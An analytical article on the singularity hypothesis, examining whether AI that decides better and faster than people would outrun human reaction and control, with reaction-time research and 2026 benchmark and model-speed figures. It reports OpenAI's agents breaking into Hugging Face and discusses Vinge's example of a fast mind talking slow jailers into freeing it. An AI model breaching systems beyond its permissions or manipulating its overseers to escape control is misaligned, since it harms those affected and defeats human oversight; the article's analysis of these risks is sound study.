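# The technological singularity and the limits of human reaction time

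## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world too fast, or too strangely, for people to predict or steer. The singularity hypothesis is that such a point is coming, because AI systems will learn to make better decisions than people do and their progress will then outrun human understanding and control. One of its supporters' arguments is that electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells fire, so a machine that thought as well as a person might also think thousands or millions of times faster, and finish whatever it did before anyone could respond.

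The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where a quantity has a singularity if it reaches infinity in finite time. A quantity that doubles every year never does, because on any given date it is still finite, however large. Few people who use the word about technology mean that anything will literally become infinite.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change is secondhand. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of the theory of computing, who died in 1957. In the article, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster, as if history were approaching "some essential singularity" past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This account is one sentence in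 a long obituary, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's. It describes acceleration in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Most writers now call such a machine a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Good observed that designing machines is also an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. He called the resulting feedback loop, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, an "intelligence explosion."

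The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out how this could lead to a sequence of increasingly capable machines. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than any that people can design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers (2010) noted in *The Singularity* that the sequence follows only if every machine does what it is capable of doing.

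Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but leaves out this condition. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he also wrote that its value to the world would be immense and could be either positive or negative.

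Speed plays a small part in Good's argument. He expected computers to have perhaps a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but he did not infer that people would be too slow to react. He pointed out that the brain does a vast number of things at once, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do the same. A few years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* had mentioned the same factor of a million only as a reason why the machine might cost less than he feared. In Good's account, people fall behind because the machine is the better designer. Even if it worked at a human pace, machines would still go on designing better machines, only more slowly.

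Good's forecasts were wrong. He first guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he thought it more probable than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century. He underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but his argument about what would happen afterward doesn't depend on the date, so the missed forecasts leave that question open.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, made "singularity" the name for this idea. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole because nobody can see through to the other side. This mattered to him as a writer, and he complained that a novelist who wanted an intelligible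 world more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that most later discussion goes back to. He defined the singularity by its cause, the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and by its effect, that "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought such entities could arise from computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

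Vinge's essay centres on speed. He argued that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would be ahead of us much as we are ahead of other animals, and to people the change might look like "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Good had allowed that such a machine might be docile, but Vinge wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

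Vinge also distinguished his view from von Neumann's. He thought acceleration alone would bring only a glut of new technology, and that the defining feature of the singularity was change driven by something smarter than a human being. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would come next. His analogy with animals has a weakness, because animals had no say in how humans came about, whereas people are building these machines and, as he conceded, can choose some of the starting conditions.

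Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term to a much wider audience, linked it to a long-run law of accelerating technology, and added the idea that people would merge with their machines.

### Three senses of the word

By 2010 the word had so many uses that Chalmers began by distinguishing three senses. In a loose sense, a singularity is any process in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, as in von Neumann's remark. In a moderate sense, which Chalmers took to be the core one, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In a strict sense, it is a point at which both speed and intelligence go to infinity.

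Chalmers argued for the moderate sense in three steps. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Second, if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Third, if that happens, there will soon be superintelligence, which he described as at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. Chalmers made this assumption for simplicity and acknowledged that others might dispute it.

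Chalmers took "soon" in this argument to mean "within decades", though he allowed that "within years" might be more accurate. Researchers call the passage from AI of about human ability to superintelligence the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on its length. A twenty-year takeoff would fully qualify as an intelligence explosion in the moderate sense, yet it would be long enough for several general elections. Someone who fully accepts Good's argument therefore still needs a further reason to think that events would move too fast for humans to respond.

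The strict sense adds a second loop, the speed explosion, in which faster AI researchers produce faster computers or programs, which speed up the researchers again. If each round took a fixed fraction of the time of the round before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a finite period. Chalmers accepted that physics forbids this. He claimed only that physical limits probably lie far above human level, so the process could go a very long way before stopping. He also insisted that the two explosions are logically independent, so either could in principle occur without the other. By his definitions, speeding up a mind with no other relevant change does not make it more intelligent.

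*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects announcements from the past year that the singularity has begun. Elon Musk said in January that we had entered it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in July. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that it had begun on 1 January. They cited a 50 percent rise in new sign-ups over a year and said that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's service had more than doubled. These striking figures bear only on the loose sense of the term, because any very useful tool could lead to a rush of new businesses.

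The most considered of the announcements came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. He described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). Clark quoted Vinge in support, but his definition, too, is closer to von Neumann's, because it does not require anything smarter than a human being, which Vinge thought essential.

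### What surpassing human decision-making can mean

The claim that machines will surpass human decision-making is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that machines make better choices, as a chess program does when it finds moves that no grandmaster would have found given a week to think.

It can also mean that machines make choices faster than people do, but not necessarily better ones. A car's airbag controller determines within a few hundredths of a second whether a jolt is a crash. An engineer could judge the same sensor readings at least as well, but not in time to protect the driver.

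It can also mean that people no longer make the choice. A spam filter may be worse than its owner at telling a real invoice from a fake one, yet the owner never sees most of what it discards. Good came close to this third meaning when he remarked that we tend to credit a machine with a judgement once it has made a decision whose logic its designers and programmers do not fully understand. People may hand a decision to a machine because it is better, because it is quicker, or because it is cheap and nobody wants the job, so the handover does not show that the machine decides well.

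### The speed argument in six premises

The argument from speed runs these meanings together. All of its parts are present in Vinge's essay, though he never lists them, and it is easier to assess as a series of separate claims:

1. Machines will decide at least as well as people.
2. They will decide much faster than people.
3. Their speed will feed their own improvement.
4. Events in the world will then move at machine speed.
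5. People and institutions cannot react at that speed.
6. Nobody will be able or willing to prevent it.

Two of these claims are less simple than they look. The fourth comes from the well-known idea of a "hard takeoff". *Intelligence explosion*, an article on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a hard takeoff as a shift in technological progress from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors. This is a claim about how fast machines could make progress, and it doesn't by itself imply that factories, armies or diseases would change at the same rate. The fifth claim depends on what counts as a reaction. Reaction time here means the whole delay between an event and a response to it, including the time it takes to notice, understand, decide and act. This is about a second or two for a driver but may be years for a regulator, so a process could be far too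 fast for the regulator and still leave the driver plenty of time.

Different groups of premises support different claims, and someone can accept one claim while rejecting the others.

| Conclusion | What it rests on | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A strong form of premise 1: machines better than anybody at designing machines | Any advantage in speed |
| Speed explosion | Premises 1 to 3, at least for AI research | Machines more intelligent than people |
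| Singularity in the strict sense | Both explosions, with no physical limit on either | Any claim about human reactions |
| Loss of control over a process | Premises 2, 4 and 5 | Superintelligence and self-improvement |

The prevention premise (number 6) can be added to any row, and adding it changes the claim from "this could happen" to "this will happen". Vinge defended the premise by appealing to competition, while Chalmers left the matter open with his qualification about defeaters.

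People most often miss the last row. A system could have the judgement of a competent clerk, never improve, and still take ten thousand actions between one human check and the next. If those actions matter and nobody can undo them, the people in charge have lost control in the ordinary sense that the actions are finished before they understand what is going on. This loss of control requires neither growth towards infinity nor more than a clerk's intelligence. Premise 1 matters only because people seldom hand over important work unless the machine seems good enough to do it.

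Such a loss of control is also much smaller than the one Vinge had in mind. It concerns one process, and it may last only until somebody shuts that process down and repairs the damage. It would leave a civilisation unable to steer itself only if the damage also spread, or were permanent, or if nobody could shut the process down. The difference between the two ideas came up in public in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an expert's view that the breach did not prove Altman right.

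As of December 2026, AI systems write software better than most professional engineers, operate laboratory equipment remotely and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. According to Kahn, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model in October, addressing more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians expect to need months or years to understand the proofs. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that AI is also speeding up AI research, which could start a runaway loop.

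## Deciding better and deciding faster

The speed argument assumes that machines will decide at least as well as people. Testing that assumption requires a standard for good decisions, and the usual one is the results the decider could have expected from the information available at the time. A doctor who prescribes the drug with the best record has decided well even if the patient has an allergy that no test would have found. A bad decision can also turn out well, as when someone bets the rent on a horse that wins. A single case therefore proves little, and comparing two deciders requires many decisions made with the same information.

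By this standard, a decision is no better for being made quickly. A chess move is equally good whether the player found it in a second or an hour. Most decisions have a deadline, though, which makes speed and quality hard to tell apart, because a slow decider may do badly only for lack of time.

### Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Speed superintelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), gives his definition of the first kind as one that can do what an ordinary human mind can do, but much faster. The forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry describes the second kind as at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

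Bostrom's simplest example of speed is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a person's brain, running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours. (That is generous. A cup dropped from a metre up lands in just under half a second, which comes to about an hour and a quarter.)

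The emulation works faster, but the quality of its work is the same. It would write the same thesis that the person would have written after four or five years of unbroken work. This is why Chalmers stipulates that speed alone is not intelligence. Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the other, since a fast enough mind would have time to work out how to build a better one. But that depends on the fast mind being capable of the work.

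Vinge made nearly the same distinction in 1993. He called a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more profound, which he found hard to describe. He considered even weak superhumanity dangerous. His example was a prisoner confined to a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

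The prisoner could do a year of planning in about half a minute of the jailers' time, giving them little chance to notice a plot. But if a jailer took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost four months to the prisoner. Vinge's example leaves out this delay, which affects how much a fast mind gains from its speed.

### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out how such a mismatch affects decisions. Chalmers counted Hutter's commentary among the four or so, out of 26 on his article, that wholeheartedly considered a singularity likely. Hutter pictured an agent, meaning anything that makes decisions, which receives information from an environment and acts on it, and asked what happens when the agent, the environment or both speed up.

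A warehouse manager might receive sales figures every evening and order stock every week. If the whole business ran ten times faster, including the sales figures, the deliveries and her own thinking, she would place the same orders for the same reasons. Nobody could tell that anything had changed without checking a clock outside the business.

In the speed argument, people are in the position the manager would be in if only her business sped up. For her, this is the same as slowing down. Ten evenings' figures arrive for each day she has to think, so she has more information for each decision but gives each item less thought. Hutter compared the benefit to having slow colleagues who suddenly answer promptly. He added that a mind with limited computing power can use only so much information, and past some point cannot even search through it. Measured in the business's time, the manager does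 worse, because she puts less thought into each week of trade.

If the manager alone speeds up, she has ten days to think about each evening's figures. News seems to reach her more slowly, but on any given day at the warehouse she has the same information as before and has thought about it ten times as long. Hutter expected this to improve her decisions, since reflection is a large part of intelligence. He also suspected that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. Once the manager has drawn every conclusion the figures support, more thinking doesn't help until the next figures arrive.

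Hutter's result is consistent with Chalmers's stipulation. Chalmers had in mind the same thinking finished earlier, whereas Hutter's fast manager makes better decisions because it does more thinking by the same deadline. Hutter found it hard to separate speed from intelligence, and left open whether a program that always gives the same answers as another, only sooner, is more intelligent.

### Games with a ceiling

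In some tasks, more thinking stops helping beyond a certain point. Hutter's plainest example is a world in which the only activity is tic-tac-toe and the only goal is to win or, failing that, to draw. Programs can easily learn a perfect strategy by playing against themselves, and nothing can play better than that. Computers in this world could become a billion times faster without becoming more intelligent, so it could have a speed explosion but never an intelligence explosion.

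Chess also has a perfect strategy: follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. Nobody can carry it out because there are far too many continuations. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so each further move that a program looks ahead multiplies the work by about 35. A program that examined every continuation would see about two moves further, one for each player, if it ran a thousand times faster, and about four moves further if it ran a million times faster. Real chess programs discard most continuations early, so they gain more from faster hardware, but they too can only approach perfect play.

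Hutter used chess to show how the choice of scale can create an apparent explosion. If perfect play scores 1 and the best program at time *t* scores *t*, the program approaches perfection as *t* approaches 1, and nothing dramatic happens. On the scale 1/(1 − *t*), its score goes to infinity in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity, even though the games are the same. Hutter considered the first scale more natural, since a program at 0.9 plays only slightly worse than one at 0.901.

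He thought that intelligence in the real world might have a ceiling too. He had earlier helped define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as a number between zero and one. The number is an agent's expected performance averaged over every environment, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real machines could come ever closer to the maximum without reaching it.

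A ceiling would be little comfort to people if they were far below it. Hutter doubted that people are close to it, though he could not rule it out, and he noted that a tiny advantage can be decisive where the winner takes everything. But his examples show that the first premise could come true without machines ever pulling far ahead. A child who knows tic-tac-toe draws with a supercomputer every time. Two players at the ceiling can differ only in speed and, outside such games, in knowledge.

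### The fast-thinking dog

If speed helps only a mind that can use it, a mind without the right abilities should gain almost nothing. Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The AI researcher Toby Walsh turned the question into an objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), observing that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess.

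Walsh was replying to people who infer from the speed of silicon that machines will become more intelligent. He argued that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, which a faster clock may not replace. He added that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up, and that no ordinary computer can solve others at any speed. Even so, in 2016 he expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth after it. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out that he had made similar arguments a year before Walsh and still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

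Walsh's point about experience holds for some tasks and not for others, and Hutter's three cases show why. A program that learns chess by playing itself speeds up its environment along with its thoughts, so it can collect a lifetime of games in a short time. Patients and harvests cannot be sped up this way, so a program that learns from them gains experience slowly. More games would not help the dog at chess, because it has no way to represent the rules or compare one plan with another. Vinge allowed that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed.

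The dog example also weakens the speed argument less than it weakens the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists it among the objections to a singularity, but warns in the same discussion that a difference in speed would make an AI very hard for people to control. Both can be true, because a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still lose every game of chess but would be extremely difficult to catch, though its legs would still limit how fast it could move.

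### When more thinking time helps

A system that can search for an answer, check it and revise it can use speed to make up for much of its weakness. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the system can recognise a right answer. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, fifty attempts raise the chance of success to about 92 percent, and a machine fifty times faster than a person can make them all in the time the person needs for one.

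The same formula applies to the dog. If *p* is zero, the dog's chance of success stays at zero however many attempts it makes. The formula fails if the system cannot recognise a right answer, because it then has fifty candidates and little basis for choosing between them.

Mathematical proofs suit this way of working because a program can check every line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these two versions of the company's newest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify. Mathematicians already had the proof, but the model had to fill in every step that they normally leave to the reader, and the checker could reject each mistake as soon as the model made it.

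AI companies now sell thinking time and speed as separate products. Claude Fable 5, released in June, has five levels of reasoning effort, according to *Behold Mythos!*, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode in which the newer model produces text up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price. Fast mode delivers an answer sooner, but it can lead to a better one only if the customer uses the time saved for more reasoning and that reasoning helps with the problem.

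More reasoning effort seems to improve language models' forecasts a little. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a leaderboard on which models score higher if they gave higher probabilities to what happened. Several models from 2025 appear twice, once under their plain name and once with the label "High", which presumably refers to reasoning effort. Three scored higher with the label: GPT-5.1 (16.07 versus 13.74), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.91 versus 12.03) and OpenAI's o3 (14.47 versus 13.61). GPT-5 scored slightly lower with it (13.59 versus 13.71).

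Four pairs are weak evidence, but changing the model made more difference than any of these changes in effort. Claude Opus 4.5, also at high effort, scored 19.54, 4.63 points above Sonnet 4.5 at the same setting. Hutter's analysis would also suggest modest gains from more effort. A forecaster cannot check an answer before the event, and thinking longer about the same news soon stops producing new conclusions.

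### AI decisions against people's in 2026

Forecasting contests come close to the standard for good decisions set out above, because they compare many judgements on public information with what later happened. Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, its term for automated forecasters built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024, where zero would be a tie and a negative number means the professionals were ahead.

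| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times out of ten. Professionals still did best individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. Simply adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far behind the team of ten.

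Other contests gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgement from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard he cites is public. On 20 August, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places.

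Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of such outstanding human forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, and that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but its first objection is sound, because a contest that settles within months cannot show who is better at forecasting ten years ahead.

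Forecasting is also only part of making a decision. Someone else chooses the question, and the forecaster does not have to act on the answer. One question this year was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A good estimate of that probability helps an investor, who still has to decide whether to buy the shares and how much to risk.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported a top score of 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, against 21.3 percent for its Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The previous version of Fable had scored 17.9 percent.

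That is a rise of more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the freelancer still did better on nearly six projects in ten. A client who cannot tell in advance which projects will fail has to inspect them all, which takes up some of the time the machine saved. The score measures quality rather than speed, since finishing early does not raise it. It also does not cover the client's earlier work of deciding that the project was worth doing, writing the instructions and setting aside the money.

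AI systems have gone further in mathematics, where they have proved famous conjectures. So the first premise already holds for some problems with checkable answers and roughly holds for short-term forecasts. It does not yet hold for most freelance projects, but the gaps have narrowed so quickly that it would be rash to reject the speed argument because of them.

People chose the goal in each of these tests. Hutter considered it hard, perhaps impossible, to define rational behaviour without reference to some goal. A high score for pursuing a goal is no evidence that the goal was worth pursuing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a good reason to take the scores seriously, but they do not test whether a machine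 would choose good goals of its own.

The tests also don't account for who is responsible for the outcome. A wrong forecast or a botched freelance project lowers an AI's score, but a human freelancer who botches a project may lose the fee, the client and, in some trades, a lawsuit. A company that gives the same job to an AI agent has to bear those losses itself, and it may learn of a bad decision only after the agent has acted on it.

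## How fast people and machines decide

The second premise of the speed argument is that machines decide much faster than people. Supporters usually compare a nerve cell with a transistor and find that the transistor is thousands or millions of times faster. Timing a person and a machine at the same job usually gives a smaller ratio, which varies enormously from job to job.

### Human reaction time

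Pressing a button when something appears is about the fastest thing a person can do on purpose. Psychologists call the delay simple reaction time because there is only one signal and one response. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's-eye flashed on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average. The screen and the mouse caused about 18 milliseconds of that, so the people's own reaction time was about 213 milliseconds.

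Averages in other large studies range from 233 to 397 milliseconds. Slow equipment can add as much as 100 milliseconds, so Woods and colleagues think many of these studies overstate how slow people are. They also measured the time each person needed to tap a finger and subtracted it from the reaction time. The remainder, about 131 milliseconds, is roughly how long people need to notice the bull's-eye.

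Having to choose takes longer. In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that each doubling of the number of options adds about the same amount of time. For N equally likely options, the Hick–Hyman law is

reaction time = a + b × log₂ N

where a covers noticing the signal and starting to move, b is the cost of each doubling, and log₂ N is the number of doublings it takes to get from one option to N.

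In *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, Sleimen-Malkoun, Temprado and Berton (2013) gave ten young adults a panel of 16 buttons in an arc, each with its own lights. Red lights first marked the buttons in play. A green light then came on beside one of them, and the volunteer had to press the button opposite. The clock stopped when the finger left its resting place. In the formula a + b log₂ n, where n is the number of buttons in play, a was 317 milliseconds and b was 77 for this group. With eight buttons, log₂ 8 is 3, so the formula gives 317 + 3 × 77 = 548 milliseconds. The volunteers averaged 569.

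| Buttons in play | log₂ N | Formula (ms) | Measured average (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 317 | 308 |
| 2 | 1 | 394 | 384 |
| 4 | 2 | 471 | 493 |
| 8 | 3 | 548 | 569 |
| 16 | 4 | 625 | 600 |

Doubling the number of options slows people less when the response is more natural. In a pilot test, each doubling added 68 milliseconds when people had to press the opposite button, but only 31 when they pressed the lit button itself. Practice also reduces the delay. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded as quickly to many options as to few.

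In all these experiments, the volunteers knew the options and the right response to each signal in advance. Most decisions take much longer because people first have to work out what the options are and which is best.

### Ten bits per second

Hick and Hyman measured choices in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight takes three bits. The volunteers who picked one button of eight in 569 milliseconds managed about 5 bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected such rates for a dozen activities and put the typical figure at about 10 bits per second.

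Their first example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute. At five characters to a word, that is 10 keystrokes per second. A keystroke carries much less information than the number of keys suggests, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English contains only about 1 bit per character. The typist's rate is therefore

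2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The general definition is I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A), the entropy of the person's actions, measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do in the next second. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H(A) is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. An observer who has the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so H(A|C) is zero for that typist. Two actions count as different only if the difference matters to the task. Whether a key goes down in 91 or 92 milliseconds doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate.

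A typist might think faster than their fingers can move, so Zheng and Meister also looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which people study the cube before they start to turn it. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second, hardly more than the typist's rate.

The rates in Zheng and Meister's table run from 4.9 bits per second, for memorising binary digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Reading is listed at 28 to 45. Some of the spread comes from the method. The rate for speech is 39 bits per second, from a study of 17 languages, but the rate for listening to English is only about 13, because they multiplied a comfortable narration speed by Shannon's 1 bit per character. Their rate for Tetris, about 7 bits per second, looks too low, since they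 count 36 possible placements for a piece and a top speed of three or four pieces per second, which gives 15 to 21.

A tenfold spread hardly affects the puzzle of why people act on so little of the roughly one billion bits per second their senses take in. It matters more when comparing people with machines that may be only tens of times faster.

The figure also leaves out most of what the nervous system does to move the body. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and a colleague later published the objection. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, accept this objection and use the figure of 10 only for language, reading and deliberate choice.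 *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, adds that all existing estimates come from people using an ordinary body to do a fixed task.

A rate in bits per second does not show how long a decision takes. The choice to accept or decline a job offer is a single bit, which would take a tenth of a second at 10 bits per second. People take days over it because they have to find out about the job and think about what they want, and none of that work counts towards the rate.

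People cannot make up for thinking slowly by thinking about many things at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between what they sense and what they do would be less puzzling. He said the reason they can't is "a deep mystery".

### Nerve cells and transistors

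Many similar estimates have followed Good's estimate that computers would have a million-fold advantage in pulse rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, use one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors can switch on and off billions of times per second, whereas even unusually fast nerve cells fire only about a hundred times per second. Even if a machine switching a billion times per second needed a thousand switches in sequence to do the work of one firing, it would think 10,000 times faster than a person (10⁹ ÷ 10³ ÷ 10² = 10⁴).

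*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website, repeats this calculation but cautions that the comparison does not predict how many switches are needed. The result depends on that number, so if one firing took ten million switches in sequence, the machine would think at human speed.

A better test of a language model's speed is to count the steps it has to take in sequence, since today's models do not imitate nerve cells one by one. The AI researcher Ege Erdil did this in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He began with the clock of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The clock ticks about a billion times per second, but little happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading a number from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading one from the next cache takes 200 to 350.

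Most of a language model's work consists of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers by multiplying and adding their entries. An Nvidia A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for even the smallest of these, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently.

A language model has to do many matrix multiplications in order. Erdil assumed about 100 layers, each of which needs the output of the layer before, and at least two multiplications per layer. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds and produce one token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The model needs that token to work out the next, so it has to go through all the layers again. It can therefore produce at most 50 tokens per second, and each token takes about 20 million ticks of the processor's clock.

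Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He described 50 tokens per second as not too far from human reading speed, but this overstates how fast people read. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, and Xie and Alanwar give the average reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words per minute, or about four per second. A model at Erdil's limit would write nine times faster than people read and almost twenty times faster than a skilled typist. His objection still shows that transistor speed is a poor measure of how fast a machine decides.

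The limit also assumes that the model's owner wants to use the chip efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens per second. Moving the model's data in and out of memory would lower that figure in practice, but the difference suggests that the limit of 50 reflects cost as much as physics.

### Model speeds in 2026

Erdil's figures describe the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia has since sold millions of newer chips, and other companies now make chips designed for fast answers. But the ordinary service for a large model has stayed fairly close to his limit. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, the August 2026 version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's flagship model produces 78.1 tokens per second.

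Special hardware or special models can generate text much faster. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has recorded many examples on his weblog. In February OpenAI was running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, at over 1,200 tokens per second in partnership with the chip company Cerebras. The same month a Canadian start-up, Taalas, reached 17,000 tokens per second with a chip built to run one particular model. In June Google released DiffusionGemma, which starts from a rough version of a whole stretch of text and refines all of it at once, instead of writing one token after another. This loosens the constraint at the centre of Erdil's argument.

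| System | Date | Tokens per second | Time for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's limit for the A100 | – | 50 | 40 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August 2026 | 78.1 | 26 s |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | at least 500 | at most 4 s |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | over 1,200 | under 1.7 s |
| Taalas chip running Llama 3.1 8B | February 2026 | 17,000 | 0.12 s |

The fastest systems in the table do not run the most capable models. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from July 2024, and Taalas stored its weights at low precision to fit them on the chip. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the slower GPT-5.3-Codex produced a much better drawing.

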